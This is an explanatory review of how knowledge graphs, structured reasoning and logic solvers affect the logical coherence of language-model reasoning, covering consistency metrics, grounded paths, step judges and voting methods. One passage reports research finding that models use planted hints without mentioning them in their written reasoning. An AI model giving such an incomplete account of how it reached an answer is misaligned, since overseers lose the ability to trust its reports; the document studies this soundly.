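# Guiding Language Models with Explicit Structure and Knowledge Graphs: Effects on Logical Coherence

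## What is coherent reasoning, and what could a graph add to it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A knowledge graph stores facts that each link two things by a labelled relation, such as "Lyon is in France" or "France has the euro as its currency". Researchers combine the two partly because the graph can supply facts that the model lacks. They also hope that the graph's links will keep the model's reasoning coherent, since it is often fluent but incoherent. Two steps may contradict each other, a step may rest on a false fact, or the conclusion may not follow from the steps even when they are true and consistent.

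Coherence therefore covers several requirements, and a method can meet one without helping with the others. Papers in this field use the word "faithful" for at least two of these requirements, which is confusing.

### How a language model writes an argument

The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding procedure picks a token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. Then the network runs again on the longer text, a loop that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out in the same way. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities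 of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text so far is "The currency of France is the". A model might give "euro" a probability of 0.92 and "franc" 0.03, with the rest spread over everything else (these figures are invented). The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the network's parameters to make a large body of text more probable. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that no term in this objective refers to the world, so a high probability means "typical, not correct". Later stages of training can reward correct answers, which changes the probabilities but not the loop that generates the text.

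A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. If $q$ is the question, $z$ the written steps and $a$ the answer, then

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_{z}P(a\mid z,q)\,P(z\mid q)$$

In practice the model usually writes one $z$ and answers from it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why the steps help. One pass through the network has a fixed depth, so it cannot carry out a computation whose length must grow with the problem. Writing steps lets the model store a partial result in the text and use it in the next pass.

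But nothing in the loop checks that the reasoning is sound. If each of three steps has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole chain is right only 73% of the time, and after a wrong step the model continues from the error as it would from any other text. The model also may not have worked out where it is going when it begins. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal state at each point in its chain of thought. One of their twelve tasks was to say whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed close to chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier tasks the early states did carry a rough signal of the answer, and a probe can miss information that is there. Still, the results suggest that the model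 mostly reasons one local step at a time.

An argument can fail even when each step is sound. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly wrote that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first. It then answered *Please Give* instead of *Moonstruck*.

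The researchers had people judge 2,598 responses from three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on questions that came with sufficient evidence. In 145 responses, every step was supported but the response as a whole was inadequate. In 69 of these, the reasoning established the right answer but the model submitted a different one. In 51 it addressed something other than the question, and in 25 it stopped too early. These 145 made up 7% of the responses whose steps were all supported, and better facts would not have fixed them.

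### Facts as a graph

Take an invented example. Ada was born in Lyon, Lyon is in France, and France uses the euro. Which currency is used where Ada was born? A knowledge graph holds the three facts as triples, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object:

- (Ada, born in, Lyon)
- (Lyon, located in, France)
- (France, currency, euro)

The subjects and objects are the nodes of the graph, called entities, and the relations are the edges between them. A path is a chain of triples in which each one starts where the last ended. Each triple is one hop, so Ada → Lyon → France → euro is a path of three hops. Real graphs are much larger. Freebase, the graph used by most benchmarks in this field, has around 88 million entities and 126 million triples.

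Knowledge graph question answering means answering such a question from the facts in the graph. A system has to match "Ada" to the right entity and "where Ada was born" to the relation *born in*. It also has to find the hop from city to country, which isn't stated in the question. The answer is formally a set of entities, since many questions have more than one correct answer. *ProgRAG* (2025), a system for this task, defines it this way.

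This matters for scoring. Suppose the question is which cities Ada has lived in, and the correct answers are Lyon, Turin and Lisbon. Hit records whether the system gave any correct answer. F1 combines precision, the share of the given answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the system gave:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

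A system that replies "Lyon, Madrid" scores a Hit. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall 1/3, so its F1 is 0.4. Replying "Lyon" alone gives an F1 of 0.5, and listing all three correct cities along with seven wrong ones gives about 0.46. Hit is the same in every case, so a system can raise it by guessing freely. Published Hit and F1 scores can differ widely. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a Hit of 73.5 and an F1 of 38.5 for ChatGPT with a chain of thought on WebQSP, a standard set of questions over Freebase. Neither measure depends on the path used to reach the answer.

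### Four properties that come apart

An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer. A set of answers is logically consistent if no contradiction arises among the replies to related questions, whether or not they are true. A path is grounded if every triple in it is in the graph. And a path entails a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the triples are. (Strictly, the Ada example also needs a rule that no triple states, namely that people in a city use the currency of its country.)

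In the table below, a model writes a path, answers the currency question, and then answers the follow-up question "Is the euro used where Ada was born?" The graph contains the three triples above, which are all true. "Correct" refers only to the first answer.

| Path the model writes | Answer | Follow-up | Correct | Consistent | Grounded | Entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada → Lyon → France → euro | euro | "Yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
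| Ada → Lyon → France → euro | euro | "No" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ada → Marseille → France → euro | euro | "Yes" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ada → Lyon → France | euro | "Yes" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ada → Geneva → Switzerland → Swiss franc | Swiss franc | "No" | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ada → Lyon → France → euro | Swiss franc | "No" | no | yes | yes | no |

A language model can give a correct answer even when its reasoning is wrong. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, a model that Luo and colleagues tested wrote a path giving Tampa as his birthplace, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) gives a hypothetical example using a benchmark question about the baseball mascot Lou Seal, whose team last won the World Series in 2014. A model could reach the answer 2014 after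 identifying the wrong team.

A grounded path that fails to entail its conclusion is easier to overlook, because each of its links is correct. Luo and colleagues present one such path as a success. It answers the question of who Niall Ferguson's wife is by going from Ferguson to his child Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct and both links are in the graph, but having a child with someone does not entail being married to them, and the same two relations could also lead from Ferguson back to himself. Their introductory example has a similar gap. They suggest that Alice could be Charlie's mother because she is married to Bob and Bob is Charlie's father, but she could also be Charlie's stepmother.

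Consistency is a property of a set of answers, so scoring questions one at a time will not reveal it. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a question-answering model called Macaw that answered yes to whether a magpie is a bird and yes to whether a bird has wings, but no to whether a magpie has wings. Consistency scores count such contradictions over many groups of related questions. Answers that are all true cannot contradict each other, but consistent answers can still be false. A model can wrongly place Ada's birth in Geneva and be consistent about it.

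Grounding does not guarantee truth either. If the graph still listed the French franc as France's currency, the path through Lyon would be grounded and would entail that the currency is the franc, but that answer would be wrong. Li and Song therefore treat a match with the graph only as support from the available evidence.

In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared how well models answered questions with how well they reasoned. They matched each step that a model wrote to the nearest triple in Freebase and checked whether the result formed a path from question to answer. On Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a benchmark of multi-hop questions, the answer score exceeded the reasoning score by an average of 15.76 points across six models. Those models are several generations old, and the method counts a true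 step as an error if Freebase lacks the fact, so the figure is better evidence that the gap exists than of its present size. The researchers also conclude that the gap grows with model size, but their CWQ results give this little support, since ChatGPT, which they treat as the largest model, had the second-smallest gap.

It is also common for a language model to have the right reasoning path and still not return the right answers. *Reward on Path* (2026) examines the questions on which a path-generating system scored an F1 below 1, which includes partly correct answers. The system had generated the reference path in 57.6% of these failures on WebQSP and 51.5% on CWQ.

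### The written steps and the computation behind them

All four properties describe what the model writes, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. For example, a model may have learned Ada's biography in training and be set to answer "euro" before it writes anything. If it then writes out the path through Lyon and France, the response has all four properties even though the path played no part in producing the answer. Conversely, a model that derives its answer from a false belief about Geneva, and writes this down, accurately reports a bad argument.

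These papers use "faithful" in two senses. Nguyen et al. and Luo et al. call reasoning faithful when its path is in the graph. Nwadike et al. call it faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and use "valid" for reasoning that is sound. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the second sense in terms of how information should move: from the prompt through the written steps to the answer, without bypassing the steps.

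One test is to replace Lyon with Geneva in the written chain, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. Another is to plant a hint. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added suggested answers to the questions it gave two reasoning models and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned using them. Models frequently use such hints without mentioning them, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The paper also cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. For questions about famous people and places, the model often does not need it, because it may remember the answer. In such a case, a graph can be used to verify the written path, but not to determine how the model computed the answer.

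### Where structure can enter

*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts graph methods by which component does the work: the model, the interface that limits the model's choices, outside software, or the layer that coordinates them. Cheng and colleagues sort methods for logical reasoning into solvers, prompts and training. Together, the two surveys suggest five places to intervene.

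- In the prompt, a system can put the three triples about Ada in front of the question, or tell the model to write its reasoning in a prescribed form. The model may still depart from either.
- At the decoder, software can give zero probability to any token that would break a rule. The rule may be a grammar, or it may be that every path must exist in the graph, in which case only "Lyon" could follow "Ada → born in".
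- In a search over the graph, the model explores step by step, choosing at each entity which edge to follow, while a separate program fetches the triples.
- With an outside solver, the model translates the problem into logical notation or a database query, and a program derives the answer. The derivation is then reliable, but only for the problem as translated.
- In training, developers can fine-tune the model on worked paths, or reward it for outputs whose paths are in the graph. This makes good paths more likely without ruling out bad ones.

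Many systems use more than one of these, and a guarantee at one stage does not carry over to the next. The system of Luo and colleagues, for instance, restricts the path to the graph, but a second model then writes the final answer without that restriction. Liu and colleagues also stress that a path must fit the question as well as exist in the graph. Suppose the graph records that Ada works in Geneva, that Geneva is in Switzerland, and that Switzerland uses the Swiss franc. If the question is where Ada was born, a decoder restricted to paths in the graph would still allow the model to follow those three triples to the franc.

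## How is logical coherence measured?

A correct answer is weaker evidence of valid reasoning when the problem is harder. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows this with grade-school maths problems on which a program can check every written step. Among the model's correct answers, 0.5% came with invalid reasoning on problems that needed 15 operations, 7.5% on those that needed 20, and 31.6% on those that needed 23.

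Few questions outside maths allow such a check. Researchers instead compare a model's answers to related questions, or examine its written steps with the help of a graph, a human reader or another model.

### Comparing answers to related questions

Negation consistency requires a model to accept exactly one of a statement and its negation. Cheng and colleagues cite a failure by LLaMA-2 70B, which answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not. Implication consistency requires a model that accepts "this is iron" and "all iron is metal" to accept "this is metal". The usual score is the share of applicable rules that the answers violate, and an implication applies only if the model accepts its premise. A model that answers "false" to everything therefore violates no implications, but it does violate negation consistency.

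In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) give formulas for measuring the logical coherence of models that compare items in pairs. For example, a model might be asked which of two cities has more people, where the cities, from most to least populous, are Paris, Marseille, Lyon and Nice. In the formulas, $X$ is the set of items and $F(x_i,x_j)$ is the model's choice when the prompt lists $x_i$ first.

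Transitivity means that if the model puts Paris above Marseille and Marseille above Lyon, it also puts Paris above Lyon. A violation shows up as a cycle. The researchers sample $M$ groups of $K$ items each, and the score is the share of these groups that contain no cycle:

$$s_{tran}(K)=\frac{\text{number of sampled groups without a cycle}}{M}$$

Order consistency, which the paper calls commutativity, is the share of pairs on which the model makes the same choice when the two items swap places in the prompt:

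$$s_{comm}=\frac{2}{|X|(|X|-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}\big(F(x_i,x_j)=F(x_j,x_i)\big)$$

For negation, the researchers also ask the opposite question, here which city has fewer people. If $\vec F$ is the model's answer to that question and $\neg F$ is the city it did not choose originally, then

$$s_{neg}=\frac{1}{|X|(|X|-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{1}\big(\vec F(x_i,x_j)=\neg F(x_i,x_j)\big)$$

Suppose a model ranks Paris above Marseille, Marseille above Lyon, Lyon above Paris, and all three above Nice. Of the four possible groups of three cities, only Paris, Marseille and Lyon form a cycle, so $s_{tran}(3)=3/4$. The only group of four contains that cycle, so $s_{tran}(4)=0$. If the model picks whichever of Marseille and Lyon comes first in the prompt, but its answers for the other five pairs don't depend on order, $s_{comm}=5/6$. The opposite question has twelve versions, since each of the six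 pairs can appear in two orders. If the model contradicts itself in three of them by naming the city it had called larger, $s_{neg}=9/12$.

A model that flipped a coin for each pair would average a transitivity of 3/4 on sets of three items. Three items have three pairs and so eight possible patterns of answers, six of which are free of cycles. With five items, only 120 of 1,024 patterns are free of cycles. (The paper mistakenly gives the number of patterns as $2^K$, but $K$ items have $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so it should be $2^{K(K-1)/2}$.) Scores for different values of $K$ are therefore not comparable.

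None of the three formulas uses the true answer. The model with the cycle got five of its first six comparisons right. A model that ranks the cities in reverse order, with Nice largest and Paris smallest, gets every comparison wrong, but it scores 1 on all three measures if it keeps to that ranking however the question is asked.

A model can also score high on one measure and low on another. The researchers tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on comparing summaries, comparing documents and ordering events. On summaries, Mistral-7B had a transitivity of 95.1% over five items but an order consistency of only 59.9%. This can happen because a model that always chose the first item shown would have perfect transitivity, ranking the items in the order the researchers listed them, but an order consistency of zero.

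Asking for a chain of thought lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task. For Gemma-2-9B on summaries, transitivity fell from 94.8% to 74.0%, while agreement with human judgements barely changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text changes the model's standard of judgement between comparisons. They also found that training a small model on consistent rankings raised its transitivity from 81.1% to 95.4%. Its negation consistency stayed near 61% until they added negated questions to the training data.

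### Rewording a question

A coherent model should treat equivalent wordings of a factual or logical question alike. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests this with 350 families of five questions. One family gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One variant replaces the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining). Others put two negations in the question, add a single negation so that the right answer becomes "no", or use the passive voice.

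A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct. The measure therefore also depends on accuracy, since a model that gave the same wrong answer to five equivalent questions would fail. In April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini without its reasoning mode answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got only 60.3% of the families fully right. If the variants had been as easy as the originals and errors independent, about 95% of families would have passed, so the results show more than ordinary error. The contrapositive caused the most trouble and the passive voice almost none.

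The larger GPT-5.4 got 86.6% of families right, but only 50% of those with nested negation (for example, three negations stacked on the statement that cats are mammals). Turning on its reasoning mode raised its nested-negation score to 94%, its score on conditional fallacies from 84% to 98%, and its score on propositional logic from 86% to 100%. But its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, and its overall score stayed at 86.6%.

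The drop occurred because GPT-5.4, with reasoning on, answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", and the benchmark marked them all wrong. Some of these answers may be defensible, depending on the questions. In traditional logic, "All unicorns have horns" entails "some unicorn has a horn", but in modern logic it doesn't, because there may be no unicorns. If the benchmark relies on such inferences, the drop partly reflects its choice of traditional over modern logic.

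Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt made little difference, raising GPT-5.4-mini's score by 1.4 points and leaving GPT-5.4's unchanged. The best model tested was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which got 96.9% of families right. All the questions came from templates, so these scores may not carry over to the ways people naturally rephrase things.

### Consistency tests built from a graph

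Knowledge graphs can supply related questions automatically, because their hierarchies record which statements imply or exclude others. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used the lexical database WordNet and the fact collection YAGO to generate a set of tests called ProbCT. Its scoring framework, ModelLog, reads the probability that the model assigns to a particular next word, such as "dog" after "A golden retriever is a", rather than asking the model questions.

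These probabilities are small even for sensible words, because many words could come next. ModelLog therefore multiplies the odds of each word by an estimate of how many plausible alternatives there are, and treats the result as the probability that the model accepts the statement. It then computes the probability that a logical rule holds, treating the statements as independent. The rule "if $P_1$ then $P_2$" fails only when $P_1$ is true and $P_2$ false. If the two statements have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rule holds with probability

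$$P(P_1\rightarrow P_2)=1-p_1(1-p_2)$$

Some rules are easy to satisfy by accident. This one holds in three of the four combinations of true and false, so a model that gave every statement a probability of one half would satisfy it with probability 0.75. ModelLog corrects for this baseline, $P_0$:

$$\rho=\frac{P-P_0}{1-P_0}$$

A score of 1 means the rule certainly holds, a score of 0 matches the baseline, and a negative score is worse than the baseline. The table gives the share of examples on which the smallest and largest Gemma-3 models beat the baseline.

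| Rule | Example | Baseline | 270 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A retriever is a dog and dogs are mammals, so a retriever is a mammal | 0.875 | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Implication | If a retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 0.75 | 79.7% | 45.2% |
| Negation | A retriever either is or is not a dog | 0.5 | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Exclusive categories | A retriever is either a mammal or a reptile | 0.5 | 48.7% | 54.7% |
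| Exclusive places | Paris is in either France or Germany | 0.5 | 18.5% | 23.8% |

The larger model does much worse on the first two rules, and Llama and Qwen models show a similar pattern. One example suggests why. After "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of", the small model gives "flea" a probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, so the rule that a flea is an insect holds with probability 0.98 and $\rho$ is 0.94. The larger model gives "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03, so the rule holds with probability 0.20 and $\rho$ is about −2.2.

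The larger model has probably learned more about this species and assigns the more specific word a higher probability. The small model passes largely because it fails to identify the flea. ProbCT therefore measures which words are likely continuations at least as much as which statements a model would accept if asked. The tests for exclusive categories have a similar weakness, because a model can fail them by giving "dog" a higher probability than both "mammal" and "reptile". Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

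The twelve models had at most 14 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. The scores for places depend heavily on how ModelLog adjusts the probabilities. One alternative adjustment raises the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's score from 23.8% to 59.4%. The negation scores remain poor under all three adjustments, staying below 24% for every model.

### Checking a path against the graph

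When a model writes its reasoning as a path, a program can look up each triple. The grounded-path ratio is the share of generated paths whose every triple is in the graph. With $P$ for the set of generated paths and $G$ for the graph,

$$\text{grounded-path ratio}=\frac{|\{p\in P:\text{every triple of }p\text{ is in }G\}|}{|P|}$$

A decoder like that of Luo and colleagues is designed to bring this ratio to 1 by permitting only paths in the graph. But a grounded path may still not suit the question, as with the path from Ada's workplace to the Swiss franc.

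Triple recall and precision come closer, because they compare the triples with those that the question requires. If $T$ is the set of triples that a system retrieves or writes and $T^*$ is the required set, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap T^*|}{|T^*|}\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{|T\cap T^*|}{|T|}$$

Suppose a system must find the currency used in Ada's birthplace. It retrieves four triples: Ada was born in Lyon, Lyon is in France, Ada works in Geneva, and Geneva is in Switzerland. Only the first two are relevant, so its precision is 1/2. The answer also requires the triple linking France to the euro, so its recall is 2/3. Even if all four retrieved triples are in the graph, they don't entail the answer without that link. A recall of 1 would show only that the premises are available, since the model may still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

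Recall also depends on the reference path, and a question can have more than one good path to its answer. *Paths-over-Graph* (2024) measures the share of required relations that appear in a system's paths, using only questions that the system answered correctly. Where few relations matched, the paper interprets this as the discovery of new paths. Some of those paths may be sound alternatives, but others could be shortcuts that happen to end at the right entity, and the ratio does not distinguish between them. It also compares relations instead of whole triples, so "born in" would count as a match even if the system had looked up the wrong person's birthplace.

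Human evaluation has the same problem when annotators use the same reference. Nguyen and colleagues had two doctoral students label 100 responses and told them to mark the reasoning as incorrect if it contained any entity or relation that was not in the reference paths. Agreement with those labels can confirm that the automatic matching works, but a true step that followed a different path would still count as an error.

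Another measure tracks where answers come from. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026), the "knowledge grounded rate" is a weighted score that distinguishes answers fully supported by the graph, answers partly supported by it, and answers the model gave from memory. The score can show when a graph system is relying on what the model learned in training instead of on the graph.

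### Judging whether each step follows

Researchers use a judge to check whether one sentence follows from others, which a lookup cannot establish. The judge may be a general language model with instructions or a model trained to score steps, known as a process reward model. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) defines the judge as a function that takes a list of premises and a claim and returns the probability that the premises entail the claim. In its example, Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. A judge might give 0.85 to the claim that she is going for an evening run, although strict logic would give 0 because she could be going to the gym. A high score can therefore mean that a claim is plausible but unproven.

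Factual and logical errors need separate labels. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) describes *REVEAL*, a collection of 1,002 model-written answers with labels for each step. The labels for the two kinds of error came from different questionnaires. One example states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the figures given, so the logical step counts as correct.

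Other benchmarks use different rules. *Hard2Verify* (2025) counts every step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong, so the conclusion about Texas would be wrong under its rule. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators mark the first false statement even if the model later corrects it. The same chain can thus receive three different verdicts, so step scores from different benchmarks are not interchangeable.

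Scoring instructions can blur the distinction further. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a judge rate "faithfulness" from 1 to 5, a single score for both freedom from contradiction and staying on topic, so a valid argument that wanders could score the same as a focused one that contradicts itself. This is also a third meaning of "faithful", besides being in the graph and reflecting the model's actual computation. The instructions in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) are clearer. They require the judge to consider whether the premises come from the problem, whether each inference is valid, and whether there are gaps, but the judge then reports only which of two explanations is better, so the separate judgements are lost. A survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), recommends keeping groundedness, validity, coherence and usefulness apart, since a step can fail on any of them.

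Judges that reward good structure may overlook errors in content. *TRACE* (2026), which scores how well an argument is built, lists cases in which valid steps lead from a false premise to a wrong answer and the argument still scores highly. A judge may also fill in a step missing from an argument. When *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) removed a calculation from a worked solution, DeepSeek-R1 excused the gap by saying that the student had done the calculation "internally".

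### How well judges agree with people

Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives as

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It has the same form as ModelLog's $\rho$: 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

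Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people recorded whether each required step was present in a model's analysis of a human rights case. They agreed 97% of the time, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.14. The paper attributes this to skewed labels, which is plausible. If each person marks 98% of steps as present, they will agree about 96% of the time by chance. The skew also means that the study has few absent steps to test whether people can spot one.

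Two studies report good agreement between a model judge and people. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter judge and two of the paper's authors decided whether responses met 664 specific criteria. They agreed on 89.3%, with a kappa of 0.76. When both linked a criterion to a step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports kappas above 0.66 on 355 steps of medical reasoning. In both studies, however, the judge had something definite to look for. The first judge used a list of criteria, and the second scored how well each step matched a reference solution and contributed to the answer. Neither had to decide whether a step follows from the ones before it.

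That task is difficult even for people. On REVEAL's logical steps, annotators reached an agreement of 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the answers because each had at least one step where fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label. By comparison, people judging only whether an answer was correct reached an average kappa of 0.80 in *Judge's Verdict*. The automatic judges tested in REVEAL, now several generations old, also did worst on logic.

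Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent and direct test in *LSR-Ben*. They collected 3,595 solutions in science and logic, had people mark the first wrong step or confirm that there was none, and asked 24 judges to do the same. Their F1 balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones, unlike the F1 used for question answering, so a judge that approves everything scores 0. The best judge, Gemini-3.8-flash with its reasoning mode on, scored 84.4 on an existing maths benchmark but 50.1 on deduction. The best process reward model scored 78.3 on the maths benchmark and 36.7 on deduction.

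Part of that gap may come from length, because a judge has more chances to pick the wrong step in a longer solution. The deductive solutions averaged 21 steps, compared with about 7 in the maths benchmark. The reference labels are also imperfect. All three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the solutions, but only after two rounds in which they could read each other's reasons and change their minds. The researchers also discarded about 15% of the solutions along the way.

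The type of error a judge makes also matters. On flawed solutions, the four best process reward models missed the first error 53% of the time and objected to an earlier, correct step 23% of the time. For the four best general models, the figures were 27% and 29%. GPT-5.5 without its reasoning mode missed only 18% but objected too early in 42%. Researchers who evaluate a graph method with a lenient judge could overstate how coherent its output is, while a harsh judge could penalise sound reasoning. Comparing two methods is safer if the same judge scores both, though it may still score one method's style more favourably.

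Automated checking is the better choice when a machine can check the steps. Nwadike and colleagues call a reasoning chain valid when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They recommend that models write their reasoning in structured forms that software can verify. Software can check the facts in a graph path this way, but not an inference that depends on an unstated rule, such as that people in a city use the currency of its country.

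### Coherence of long text

In research on summaries and other long texts, "coherence" usually means that the sentences are well organised and easy to follow. SummEval, a standard collection, contains 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 texts, with human ratings for coherence, fluency, consistency and relevance. Researchers can ask a model to rate a summary or to choose the more coherent of two. The best model Liu and colleagues tested agreed with people on 74.9% of such pairs.

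A text can do well on this measure and still be illogical. For example, a biographer might write that Ada was born in Lyon, that Lyon is a Swiss city, and that she therefore grew up paying in francs. This is easy to follow, but Lyon is in France, and being born in a city does not entail growing up there. Conversely, if someone shuffled the numbered lines of a proof, readers would find it incoherent, although its premises would still entail its conclusion.

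## Can a prescribed reasoning structure or a logic solver improve coherence?

Structure can improve coherence even when it adds no facts. A program can compare several chains of thought, developers can train a model to mark which steps depend on which, or a logic solver can do the deduction. Only the solver guarantees that a conclusion follows from its premises, and that guarantee applies only to the model's translation of the premises.

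### Voting and searching over chains of thought

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed the simplest of these methods. The model answers the same question $N$ times, with some randomness, and a program returns the most common final answer. If $y_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, the result is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i=y]$$

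Voting across 40 reasoning chains raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Voting works when a model's wrong answers vary. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its chains and spreads the other 70% over many wrong ones, the right answer still wins. If 40% of the chains agree on one wrong answer, that answer wins, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more likely. Voting also ignores the steps, so two chains that reach the same answer through contradictory steps both count as votes for it. Despite its name, self-consistency doesn't test whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

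In 2023, Yao and colleagues replaced the separate chains with a search called tree of thoughts. An outside program prompts the model for several possible next steps, has it rate the resulting partial solutions, and chooses which to extend. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways of choosing. Breadth-first search keeps the best $b$ partial solutions at each depth. Depth-first search follows the most promising one and backtracks if it fails.

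The best-known test of the tree search was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 2, 4, 6 and 9, the model might propose 9 − 6 = 3, which leaves 2, 3 and 4, or 9 × 6 = 54, which leaves 2, 4 and 54. A good rater keeps the first, because 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles with a chain of thought and 74% with the tree search.

Graph of thoughts, which Besta and colleagues published the same year, also lets the program merge partial results. To sort a long list, the model sorts several short pieces and then combines them. This cut the median sorting error by about 62% compared with tree of thoughts, at over 31% lower cost. However, someone has to plan the splitting and merging for each kind of task. In both methods, the model usually rates its own steps, so a bad step is kept if the model rates it highly.

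Models trained to reason at length now do some of this within a single chain, which leaves less for an outside program to add. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found frequent backtracking in a reasoning trace from OpenAI's o1 and many self-checking steps in DeepSeek-R1's. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that using 20 chains instead of one raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, by only 0.4 points. On the maths problems of MATH-500, 15 chains raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 98% to 99.6%, removing four-fifths of its remaining errors but using about 15 times as much computation. Both benchmarks may be too easy to show where voting still helps, and Loo had a model pick the best-supported answer instead of counting votes.

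*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) also found that increasing the number of samples from one to eight appeared to help about three times as much without reasoning as with it. Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, which makes voting less effective, but it also makes them rarer.

### Reasoning written as a graph

Newer methods train the model to write its own graph. *From Chains to Graphs* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Self-Graph Reasoning. The model writes a list of edges, each of the form "A leads to B", and then its answer. One test question asks how many sisters each of Alice's brothers has if Alice has four brothers and three sisters. In its graph, the trained model makes separate branches for brothers and sisters, adds Alice to her three sisters, and gets four.

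These edges are looser than logical steps. In the same graph, "Alice exists" leads to "Consider family members related to her", an instruction, which can't be true or false. Another edge, in one of the training graphs, goes from the claim that some people have trouble falling asleep to the claim that some people use sleeping pills. The second claim is plausible given the first but doesn't follow from it.

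To make the training data, the researchers gave GPT-4o 12,547 exam questions from the logic benchmark LogiQA, together with the correct answers. GPT-4o generated three graphs for each question and merged them into one. The researchers discarded graphs that ended in the wrong answer and did other cleaning, which left 9,869. Because GPT-4o had been given the answers, a graph that ends in the correct one is little evidence that its steps support it. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B to write a graph before answering.

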